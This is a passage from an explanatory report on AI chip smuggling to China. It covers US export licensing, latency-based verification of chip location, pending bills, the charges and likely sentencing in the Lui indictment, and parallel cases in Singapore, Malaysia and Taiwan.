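Few licensed chips have reached the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, about seven months after the rule took effect. The US licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 units, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A Chinese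 company that wants a large cluster on the mainland may therefore have no practical legal source for these chips, even though the rules allow licensed sales in principle.

### How a chip can show where it is

Most of the deceptions in these prosecutions involved paperwork or labels, such as a false end user, a misleading label on a box, or a serial number moved to a dummy server. Several proposed remedies would instead have the chip itself provide evidence of its location.

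The usual method relies on signal delay. A trusted computer at a known location, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

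**Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2**

If the landmark is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometers away, so a chip there could pass. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a signal through fiber would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. Even a radio signal traveling in a straight line at the speed of light would need about 17 milliseconds.

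A dishonest owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection. Regulators would need landmarks fairly close to the data centers they wanted to check, and could use several landmarks to narrow the location further.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would not identify a building, but it is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

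The check would have caught the dummy servers in the New York case, which could not have answered at all. It has several limits, however:

- It cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet. Silence would be a reason to send an inspector, but it does not show where the chip went.
- It cannot tell who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting a server in Kuala Lumpur over the internet would look the same as a Malaysian one.
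- It depends on the secret key. If someone could copy the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen.

The last problem matters for older hardware. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, can cryptographically check a GPU's identity only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin generation, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, a summary of the company's announcement. The H100, which is older than both, can still run the software and report delays, but its reports are easier to fake.

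### Nvidia's objections, and what it now requires

Nvidia has had to reassure customers that location checks would not give anyone else control over their chips. China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned the company over fears that verification features could act as backdoors for the US government. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported. A system that only measures delay does not need to read a customer's data or be able to switch off a GPU. Nvidia has also published the source code that runs on customers' servers so they can inspect it. These points are unlikely to satisfy a government that distrusts the company, and Chinese suspicion could cost Nvidia sales even if it is mistaken.

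In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

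Nvidia's later actions make the feasibility objection hard to maintain. Its Fleet Intelligence software was optional when the company announced it in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The system estimates GPU locations partly from communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

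This probably would not have stopped the alleged Earthmade shipments. Lumber and freight companies are not neoclouds, and Earthmade bought its servers from manufacturers rather than from Nvidia. A requirement that applied to every chip, whoever bought it, would be harder to avoid.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, comes closer to that. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips that leave the country. As drafted, the requirement could mean facility inspections, written statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

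The law's effect would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department wrote the details, including which of these it chose. A written statement would add little to the certificates sellers already collect, such as the two that English allegedly signed falsely in the Georgia case. Inspectors can be fooled or entertained, as the New York indictment alleges. Signals are the hardest to fake, but the industry resisted them most.

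Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, Faisal reported. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

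The same package would include the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's version in July. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The administration could still license H100 sales, but Congress could block the license. A third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

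Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that these measures should be left out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Nvidia successfully lobbied against a related measure in 2025, but at a Senate hearing in December, Banks said that Huang now claimed to support the Overwatch bill.

### Informants, distributors and BIS staff

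CNAS also recommends paying informants. Its model is a program run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that pays people 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information helps the government collect. The program has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties.

Under a similar rule for exports, the maximum civil penalty for the $7.6 million order in January 2024 would be about $15 million. An employee who saw the paperwork and reported it could receive $1.5 million to $4.6 million. But the government can pay a share only of what it collects, and front companies often have little money left, so rewards would work better against manufacturers and established distributors. The Georgia investigation may have begun with an anonymous tip, so some people may come forward without payment.

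A bipartisan group of senators introduced a reward bill in April 2025. It is not among the three bills Scott cleared for the defense package, and there appears to be no public report that Congress has passed it. CNAS also suggested letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposes more controls on the first sale. Under the proposal, which has not been adopted, the government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies and digital shipping documents that are harder to forge. Certification would have been an obstacle for a company as new as Earthmade, but it would also be an obstacle for honest new resellers.

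All of these measures would give BIS, a small agency, more work. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, only part of which went to enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, an increase of 64 percent. The defense package won't settle the agency's budget, which Congress decides in separate spending bills.

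BIS expected the January rule to bring about 100 additional license applications a year. The November rule covers five more countries, including two of Asia's main data center hubs, and gives cloud companies that already serve large Chinese customers 90 days to get a license. BIS will have to review those applications while also looking for sellers who don't apply.

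## October 2026: the charges and what prosecutors must prove

On Tuesday, September 29, 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Lui on three counts. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in private and normally hears only the prosecutors' side. To indict, at least 12 of them must find probable cause that the person committed the crimes, a far lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required at trial. IANS reported that the court kept the indictment sealed until agents arrested Lui that Thursday. Courts often seal indictments so that defendants don't learn of the charges and flee or destroy records.

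### The first hearing and the question of bail

Official sources gave different days for Lui's first court appearance. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) put it on the afternoon of the arrest. MyNewsLA, citing the US Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, put it on the next day, Friday, October 2. Friday seems a little more likely, because that office is handling the case and MyNewsLA published its story about 45 minutes after the national announcement. Both accounts described the hearing as upcoming, and there appears to be no public report of what happened there.

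Lui was also due to be arraigned, a hearing where the court would tell him the charges and ask for his plea. Nearly all federal defendants plead not guilty at that stage, including many who later make a deal. No news report appears to give Lui's plea, the bail decision, the trial judge's name or a trial date, and none appears to quote a defense lawyer. The court's docket should record most of this.

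Federal law requires a trial to start within 70 days of the defendant's first appearance, which would be around December 11. Judges routinely extend this deadline when a case involves many documents or foreign evidence, so a trial in 2027 or later is more likely.

According to the fuller press accounts, prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail as a flight risk. To succeed, they must show that he is more likely than not to flee, and that no conditions, such as a bond or an ankle monitor, would reasonably assure his return to court. The leading decision from the federal appeals court that covers California, *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), also concerned a man accused of illegal exports. The court ordered Motamedi, an Iranian citizen, released on bond, and held that the strength of the evidence was the least important factor a judge should weigh.

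Lui's home and business are near Los Angeles, and courts have released defendants in other chip cases on bond. Prosecutors could argue against release by citing the long sentence he might face and his alleged contacts abroad. A judge would probably worry most about the money. Earthmade allegedly took in $176 million, and even a small part of that would be enough to live comfortably in another country. Most of it presumably went to the manufacturers, though, so a judge would want to know how much was left.

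### The three counts

The press reports name the charges without giving section numbers, but their wording and the maximum sentences point to these statutes:

| Count | Statute | Core of the offense | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate ECRA and the EAR | 50 U.S.C. § 4819 | Willfully agreeing with someone else to export controlled goods without a license | 20 years |
| Outbound smuggling | 18 U.S.C. § 554 | Sending goods out of the country, or helping to, knowing that the export is illegal | 10 years |
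| Conspiracy to launder money | 18 U.S.C. § 1956(h) | Agreeing to move money in order to promote or hide certain crimes | 20 years |

The first count's 20-year maximum suggests that prosecutors charged it under the export statute's own conspiracy provision rather than the general federal conspiracy law, which carries a maximum of five years.

None of the three counts has a minimum dollar value, so a jury could convict Lui over a single shipment without deciding whether the total was $300 million.

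### Conspiracy to violate the export laws

Prosecutors would have to prove three things for this count:

1. Lui and at least one other person agreed to send goods to China that needed a license, and to do so without one.
2. Lui joined the agreement knowing its aim and intending to help achieve it.
3. Lui acted willfully.

The crime is the agreement itself, so prosecutors don't have to show that a server reached China. That is why they could charge the Georgia defendants with conspiracy after both of their orders had failed. The statute doesn't mention an "overt act", a concrete step to carry out the plan, and the Supreme Court has held that prosecutors need not prove one under other conspiracy laws that don't mention it.

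Prosecutors must show that the planned exports would have broken the law. In a Texas case, Justice Department lawyers cited a provision of ECRA that forbids conduct contrary to the export regulations. They also cited the regulations' General Prohibition One, which bars sending a controlled item to a listed country without a license. Prosecutors in the Lui case would probably need a BIS expert to explain how the rules classified the servers, and a certificate that neither Lui nor Earthmade had a license.

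To establish the agreement, prosecutors allege that Lui and a co-conspirator arranged the flight to Kuala Lumpur and that he and others gave manufacturers false documents. Doing business with a smuggler does not by itself make someone a conspirator. In 1940 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of people who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, even though some of the sellers may have known what the buyers were making. Three years later it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use. The Court reasoned that morphine was a restricted product and that the company had encouraged the large orders for years.

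H100 servers are closer to morphine than to sugar in this respect, because whether the sale was legal depended on the buyer's country and identity. The alleged growth from 27 servers to 512 in about three months would also help prosecutors argue that Lui had a stake in the scheme and wasn't an indifferent supplier.

### What "willfully" means

In an export case, "willfully" has to mean more than "on purpose," its ordinary meaning, because Lui could have shipped servers to Malaysia on purpose without committing a crime.

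The Supreme Court gave the usual definition of "willfully" in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan had used other people to buy pistols in Ohio and resold them on New York street corners without a dealer's license. He argued that prosecutors had not shown he knew about the licensing law. The Court held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, which they could do with evidence that he had the serial numbers filed off. The appeals court that covers California applied the same approach to trade sanctions in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010).

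Prosecutors must therefore prove that, when Lui took part in the scheme, he knew the servers were going to China and knew it was illegal to send them there. They do not have to prove that he had heard of entry 3A090 or could calculate a chip's processing performance.

Suppose that four sellers ship identical servers to the same company in Kuala Lumpur, and the company forwards all of them to Shenzhen:

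| What the seller had in mind | Willful violation? |
|---|---|
| Believed that the company would use the servers in Malaysia | No |
| Never thought about it, although a careful seller would have asked | No, though BIS might look for a civil violation |
| Knew the servers were going to China, but honestly thought this was legal | No |
| Knew they were going to China and that this was illegal | Yes |

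The servers' journey is the same in every row, so a jury cannot determine from the journey alone which seller Lui was. But if every one of dozens of shipments went on to China within weeks, a jury might reasonably doubt that the American supplier was unaware of it.

Prosecutors can also rely on deliberate ignorance, as BIS can under the export regulations. Federal judges in California instruct juries that this requires both awareness of a high probability that something is true and a deliberate effort not to find out. A seller who told a customer "don't tell me where these are going" could meet that standard, but not one who was only careless or who foolishly but sincerely believed the customer's story.

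### Outbound smuggling

The smuggling statute makes it a crime to "fraudulently or knowingly" send goods out of the United States contrary to any law or regulation. Prosecutors need to prove that Lui sent the servers abroad or tried to, that the export broke a law, and that he knew it did. The statute also covers people who buy, sell or help move goods before the export, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. Showing that a freight company or customer was the official exporter would therefore not help Lui much.

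Unlike the conspiracy counts, the smuggling count requires an actual shipment or an attempt at one. The indictment contains only one such count, while prosecutors in the Florida case charged several exports separately. The count is most likely based on the January 2024 order, because prosecutors have described it in the most detail, but it could also cover several shipments together.

Prosecutors can argue that the export broke a law other than the license requirement. If someone entered Malaysia as the final destination in the government's export database, knowing that the servers would continue to China, the false entry could itself make the export illegal. Under that theory, prosecutors would still have to prove what Lui knew about the destination.

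### Conspiracy to launder money

In cases like this one, prosecutors often use a money laundering provision that covers sending money into or out of the United States with the intent to promote certain crimes. The money itself doesn't have to come from a crime. If a company in Kuala Lumpur earned $10 million from selling plywood and wired it to California to pay for servers that both sides intended to smuggle, the transfer could count as laundering.

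Outbound smuggling is one of the qualifying crimes listed in the statute. To convict Lui, prosecutors would have to prove that he agreed with someone to make such transfers and joined the agreement knowing its purpose. They do not have to prove an overt act, as the Supreme Court held in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005).

This count is based on alleged payments of more than $176 million from the two Malaysian companies. Honest sales would have produced similar transfers, so this count, like the other two, depends on the disputed question of whether Lui thought the servers were staying in Malaysia. If a jury believed he did, the payments would be ordinary revenue and he should be acquitted of all three charges.

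Prosecutors might also argue that the companies used the transfers to hide where the money came from. They would then have to show that the money was already the proceeds of a crime, which would be easier for later payments than for the first. Public accounts do not make clear which theory prosecutors chose.

A money laundering conviction can carry a fine of up to twice the value of the funds involved, or about $352 million based on the alleged payments. The government can also seek forfeiture of the money and anything bought with it.

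### The packing list, the false papers and the email

These are the three most specific pieces of evidence in the official account, and they help prosecutors with different parts of the case.

The packing list could help prosecutors show that Lui knew the law. If he read its warning about China, he could hardly claim he thought an unlicensed sale there was legal. Prosecutors would need to show who wrote the list and who received it. If Earthmade prepared it, Lui or an employee probably typed or approved the warning. If the warning was a manufacturer's standard text, many honest buyers received it too. Either way, the list is weak evidence that he knew where these servers were going, and a defense lawyer could argue that a smuggler would not have left the warning in the box.

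The alleged false papers could be much stronger evidence. A seller whose real customer is allowed to have the goods has little reason to invent a fake one. If prosecutors can show that Lui made up the end users himself, a jury could infer that he knew where the servers were really going and that this was a problem. The missing serial numbers supported a similar inference against Bryan.

The papers would be less damaging if the Malaysian companies supplied the names and Lui passed them on. Resellers also sometimes hide a customer's identity from a manufacturer because they fear the manufacturer will approach the customer directly. That might explain why a false name was given, but not a false country.

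A co-conspirator allegedly wrote the March 2024 email after the 27 servers had left the United States, and the public accounts do not indicate that Lui received a copy. The email may therefore be more useful to prosecutors as evidence about the later orders than about the one it describes. If they can show that Lui knew by March that the first batch had gone to China, he would have great difficulty explaining an order for 512 more servers in April.

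Prosecutors may also have to persuade the judge to admit the email. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. An exception covers statements that a co-conspirator makes during the conspiracy and to advance it. To apply the exception, the judge would have to find it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed and that both Lui and the writer belonged to it, and could not rely on the email alone.

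It is debatable whether the email advanced the conspiracy, because telling a government official that restricted servers had gone to China seems a strange way to help a secret scheme. Prosecutors could answer that the writer wanted to satisfy the official so that later shipments would not be held up. They could also avoid the problem by calling the writer as a witness, if that person is cooperating and within reach of an American court.

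In several other chip cases, prosecutors have private messages in which defendants discussed China or false paperwork. The public accounts of the Lui case do not appear to include such a message from Lui. Investigators may well have one, since an indictment does not have to include all the evidence. The public evidence that somebody diverted the 27 servers looks stronger than the evidence that Lui knew they would be diverted.

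### Possible defenses

Lui's lawyers do not appear to have set out a defense in public. The most natural one would be that the Malaysian customers deceived him. That would be consistent with the fact that the customers paid from Malaysia and the servers went there first, but less consistent with the fuller accounts, which describe one customer as a lumber and plywood business.

A defense based on ignorance of the law seems weaker. People who export restricted computers for a living usually know that the law limits sales to China, and if Lui knew the papers were false, that would suggest he knew about the limits too.

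His lawyers could also dispute whether particular servers needed a license, but that argument would help mainly with any RTX 4090 machines shipped before November 17, 2023.

If the sales manager described in the fuller accounts testifies, the defense will almost certainly attack the manager's motives. Someone who hopes to avoid charges has a reason to tell prosecutors what they want to hear, and judges warn juries to treat such testimony with caution. Prosecutors could largely counter that attack with documents that match the testimony.

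The defense could also challenge the tracing of the servers. Serial numbers recorded in Malaysia or Hong Kong may be incomplete, and foreign witnesses may refuse to travel. These problems would weaken the smuggling count and the $300 million claim more than the conspiracy counts.

### Whether the later rules matter to sales in 2024

Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licenses for direct sales of H100s to China, so Lui's lawyers might ask why he should go to prison for something the government now sometimes allows. That argument would almost certainly fail as a legal defense, because exporters still need a license and prosecutors allege that Lui had none.

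Even a complete repeal would probably not have helped. A federal law from 1871 preserves penalties for offenses committed before Congress repeals a statute, unless the repeal expressly cancels them. In a similar case, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), prosecutors accused the company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during a presidential arms embargo. The president had lifted the embargo before the indictment, but the Supreme Court let the prosecution continue.

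The change might have more influence on sentencing. A judge could reasonably see a chip that officials may now license as less dangerous than one they would always refuse. Prosecutors would answer that Chinese buyers gained the most from H100s in 2024, when few better chips existed.

The Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws prevents prosecutors from using the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia to criminalize a genuine sale to a Malaysian user in 2024.

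### Why the maximum is not a forecast

If convicted, Lui is unlikely to receive anything near the 50 years that the three maximums add up to. Congress set each maximum for the most serious version of the offense, and the maximum for the export count would be the same if it involved only one server. Judges also normally let sentences for related counts run at the same time.

Judges start sentencing with the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. The guidelines assign an "offense level" based on the facts of the crime, and a table converts that level and the defendant's criminal record into a sentencing range in months. Section 2M5.1, the guideline for export offenses, sets the starting level at 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls" and at 14 for most other violations.

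Prosecutors and the defense could dispute which of those levels applies. In its regulations, BIS gives "regional stability" as the main reason for controlling these chips and treats "national security" as a separate category, so a defense lawyer could argue for level 14. The prosecutors' position seems stronger, because courts consider a control's purpose as well as its label, and in the Texas filing the US Department of Justice quoted BIS's aim of protecting "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

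As an illustration, suppose that a jury convicts Lui on all three counts, that he has no criminal record, and that the judge does not find that he led the scheme:

| Step | National security control | Other control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for the export offense | 26 | 14 |
| Conviction under the main money laundering statute | +2 | +2 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 26 | 14 |
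| Guideline range | 63 to 78 months | 15 to 21 months |

If the judge instead found that Lui had led an extensive laundering operation, his offense level would rise by four and he would lose the two-level reduction. The first column would then total level 32, with a range of 121 to 151 months. A guilty plea would usually lower the level by three, reducing the table's range of 63 to 78 months to 46 to 57 months.

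Under the sentencing guidelines, the offense level for fraud rises with the loss, but the value of the goods does not affect the level for export violations. An exporter who smuggles $7.6 million worth of servers starts at the same level as one who smuggles $300 million worth. The guidelines' commentary does let a judge consider the volume of trade, the amount of planning and the threat to American security when choosing a sentence, and all three would probably count against Lui.

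A prison sentence of roughly five to ten years therefore seems a sensible guess after a trial conviction, but it could be much shorter or longer because judges can depart from the guidelines.

### Where the public accounts differ

The most serious disagreement is about the customer. In the Department of Justice announcement, Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said Lui allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. Reports of the indictment mention only a China-based buyer for the 27 servers, and the fuller ones describe an industrial buyer in Hangzhou.

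Both descriptions could be accurate. The Chinese state owns many industrial companies, and the Hangzhou buyer might have received one batch while government bodies received others. Rozhavsky may also have been speaking imprecisely. The announcement's statement from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the Pentagon, does not name a military buyer either. Until prosecutors produce evidence, "a buyer in China" is the safer description. Prosecutors don't need to prove more than that about the buyer for any of the three counts, although a sale to the government could lead to a longer sentence.

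The accounts also differ on when the scheme ended. Official descriptions cover 2023 and 2024, but in the fuller accounts the conspiracy lasts until August 2026. Prosecutors often charge a conspiracy as running well past the last known transaction, for instance because of late payments or an attempt to mislead investigators. If shipments continued into 2026, the public accounts have left out a large part of the case. If the last 20 months involved only a cover-up, the defense could cite *Grunewald v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court held that hiding a finished crime does not by itself extend the conspiracy. Either way, the normal five-year deadline for bringing charges would not have passed.

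The Department of Justice put the servers' value at "more than $300 million", while fuller accounts give "nearly $300 million". The difference could be due to rounding, or the figures could cover slightly different sets of orders. It would have almost no effect on the outcome.

The reported allegation about dummy servers probably does not belong to the Lui case. IANS quoted John Eisenberg, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, as saying that the indictment described "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". Nearly the same sentence appeared six months earlier in the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, about the New York case, where dummy servers are central. The department's current announcement about Lui has a different quotation from Eisenberg and does not mention dummy servers.

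The department edited that page about an hour and a half after publishing it, so an early version may have reused the old sentence by mistake. This is a guess, but the quotation IANS printed uses the term "SI technology", which the government had only just adopted.

Singh wrote that the GPUs are commonly used for AI, while the official announcement refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) applications". The wording differs because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the older term, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and nobody has alleged that the buyers of these servers had built one.

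On October 6, five days after the arrest, the Justice Department told its staff to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in court filings "when appropriate", according to *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026). Prosecutors could therefore use the term in this case. The defense might object that jurors would find a man accused of smuggling "super intelligence" more frightening than one accused of smuggling computers. The export rules use neither "AI" nor "super intelligence" in the tests that decide whether a server needs a license.

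The reports agree that Lui is the only person charged in this indictment. Prosecutors have not charged Earthmade, but they could add the company or the unnamed co-conspirators in a superseding indictment. They have not charged Nvidia either, and the official announcement does not accuse it of wrongdoing.

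## Inquiries in Asia and at Nvidia, July to December 2026

The servers in the Lui case allegedly left the United States for Malaysia and Singapore. American agents cannot search warehouses or make arrests in either country without local permission, so finding out what happened to the servers there depends partly on Asian police and customs officers. By the autumn of 2026, authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan had opened cases over AI servers, mostly under laws that have little to do with American export rules.

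### Singapore's case against the Aperia Group

Singapore's investigation became public in late February 2025, when three men appeared in court on charges of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, gave details on March 3. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro and went on from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia. He said the inquiry had started with an anonymous tip, not a request from another government.

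Gao and Hawkins noted that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but that chips delivered there accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue. Multinational companies often pay through a Singapore office for equipment they install elsewhere, so the billing figure can overstate Singapore's part in the chip trade and is a poor measure of smuggling.

By April 2026 Singapore police were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they charged four companies, the first to be charged in the case. Three belong to the Aperia Group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) names the group's accused officers as chief executive Alan Wei, chief financial officer Jenny Lim and head of sales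 Aaron Woon.

The main accusation is that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three officers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, was allegedly part of a separate deception. Its controller, Li Ming, is accused of telling Supermicro in November 2023 that the company would keep its servers and lease them out. The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* reported that the four individuals had not entered pleas as of July 1.

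The police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million), and allege that about S$38 million of the price came from crime. Wei faces a money laundering charge over the purchase.

The alleged false statements began in the same month that the stricter American chip rule took effect and, according to the fuller accounts, Earthmade was founded. The timing probably reflects shared incentives rather than coordination, since a rule that makes direct sales harder creates work for middlemen in many places at once.

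### Who brought the charges over 917 servers

Singapore, not Malaysia, brought the November charges over 917 servers. The two countries are easy to confuse here because Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* and other reports covered their inquiries together.

The defendants are Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national, and two companies where Shi was an officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Aperia International allegedly sold them the servers from May 2024 to February 2025, in 41 deals averaging about 22 servers each. If so, Aperia was reselling machines in bulk while its officers were allegedly telling suppliers that the group would use what it bought.

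EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reported that NJ Global faces 35 counts and Superphi six. Shi faces all 41 for allegedly consenting to the purchases. Police describe the offenses as money laundering because the servers were allegedly the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. According to the charges, the companies had "reasonable grounds to believe" this. That is a lower standard than in the Lui case, where American prosecutors must prove that Lui actually knew the exports were illegal. All three defendants are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

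The number of servers, 917, is close to the rough estimate of 1,070 for the whole Lui case, but their value may be much lower. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) gives a value of more than US$100 million, or at least $109,000 per server. At the price in Earthmade's January 2024 order, they would have cost about $258 million. Either many of the servers held cheaper chips, or their value was far above US$100 million. Boult writes for a company that sells identity checks, and the US$100 million figure has little other support.

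The charges concern how two companies acquired the servers. The police have not publicly said where the servers ended up, though Tom's Hardware calls them "smuggled" in its headline.

### Malaysia's permit rule and the airport seizures

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Exporters also had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The rule applies even to goods that spend a few hours at an airport on their way to another country.

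On October 15, 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Malaysia's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). The shipping papers described them as electric components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said the servers were going from one Asian country to another without the required permit, but she named neither country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

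**$12.2 million ÷ 30 servers = about $407,000 per server**

This is about 45 percent more than Earthmade allegedly paid per server in January 2024. The chips may have been a newer generation, which would fit the estimate that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips.

Aspalila linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone. The two seizures total 102 servers, but it is hard to tell whether that is a large share of the traffic because nobody outside the syndicate knows how many shipments customs missed.

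If the permit rule had been in force in early 2024, whoever sent the 27 servers from Kuala Lumpur to China on the alleged Earthmade route would have needed Malaysia's permission as well as a BIS license. The rule came about 16 months after the alleged email to the Malaysian official, which may help explain why someone might have told that official about the transshipment so openly.

### The Taiwanese indictment

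Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 AI servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. At eight GPUs per server, those 74 would hold about 590 GPUs. The case is small compared with the American ones, but prosecutors have given a destination for 57 percent of the servers. In the Lui case, American prosecutors have publicly described an onward route for about 11 percent of the estimated total.

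The New York case also involves Taiwan, because servers allegedly went from Supermicro's facilities there to a buyer in Southeast Asia. Like Malaysia, Taiwan requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods, so a shipment can break local rules as well as American ones.

### What local law can and cannot reach

*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although it expects companies to take them into account and does not accept fraud as a way around them. An unlicensed shipment of H100s from Singapore to Shenzhen can therefore violate American law without being a crime in Singapore. The police can bring a case only if someone lied in Singapore or committed another offense there.

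| Country | Typical offense | What prosecutors mainly need to show | What can fall outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export or re-export without a license | The item needed a license for China, and the defendant knew the shipment was illegal | Sales to a buyer who was honestly believed to be the end user |
| Singapore | Fraud on a supplier, or handling its proceeds | Someone dishonestly made a false statement about the end user | Resale to China by a company that told no lies |
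| Malaysia | Moving US-origin AI chips without a permit, or declaring them falsely | The goods needed a permit and had none, or the papers were wrong | Shipments before July 2025 with accurate papers |

Fraud charges have advantages for prosecutors. They can build a case from emails between a buyer and a supplier, without tracing a server through three countries or proving that anyone understood the American control list. In Singapore, each fraud charge also carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American export offense.

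It also leaves a large gap. Suppose a Singaporean company buys 50 servers for its own data center, truthfully tells the manufacturer so, and sells them to a Chinese customer a year later with accurate customs papers. BIS would consider the sale an illegal re-export, but Singapore's police might have nothing to charge. They might also have nothing to charge if the manufacturer knew the real destination, because a defendant could argue that the manufacturer was not deceived. That argument could arise in cases involving Supermicro, given what American prosecutors allege about some of its employees.

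The distinction could affect the Lui case if prosecutors want to bring someone from Malaysia to trial in Los Angeles. The United States has extradition treaties with both Malaysia and Singapore, but countries usually extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both places. Using false papers would probably meet that test more easily than breaking a BIS rule.

Investigators in Singapore still wanted to know where the servers had gone. According to the ministry, Supermicro "provided limited cooperation". The ministry said Singapore raised this with US authorities on July 7, 2025 and asked the Justice Department and FBI several more times from September, but received limited information or assistance about the company. American prosecutors may have been reluctant to share evidence while they were secretly conducting the investigation that led them to charge Supermicro's co-founder in March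 2026. Even so, the limited help seems inconsistent with years of American pressure on Singapore to do more.

### Responses to the Lui case

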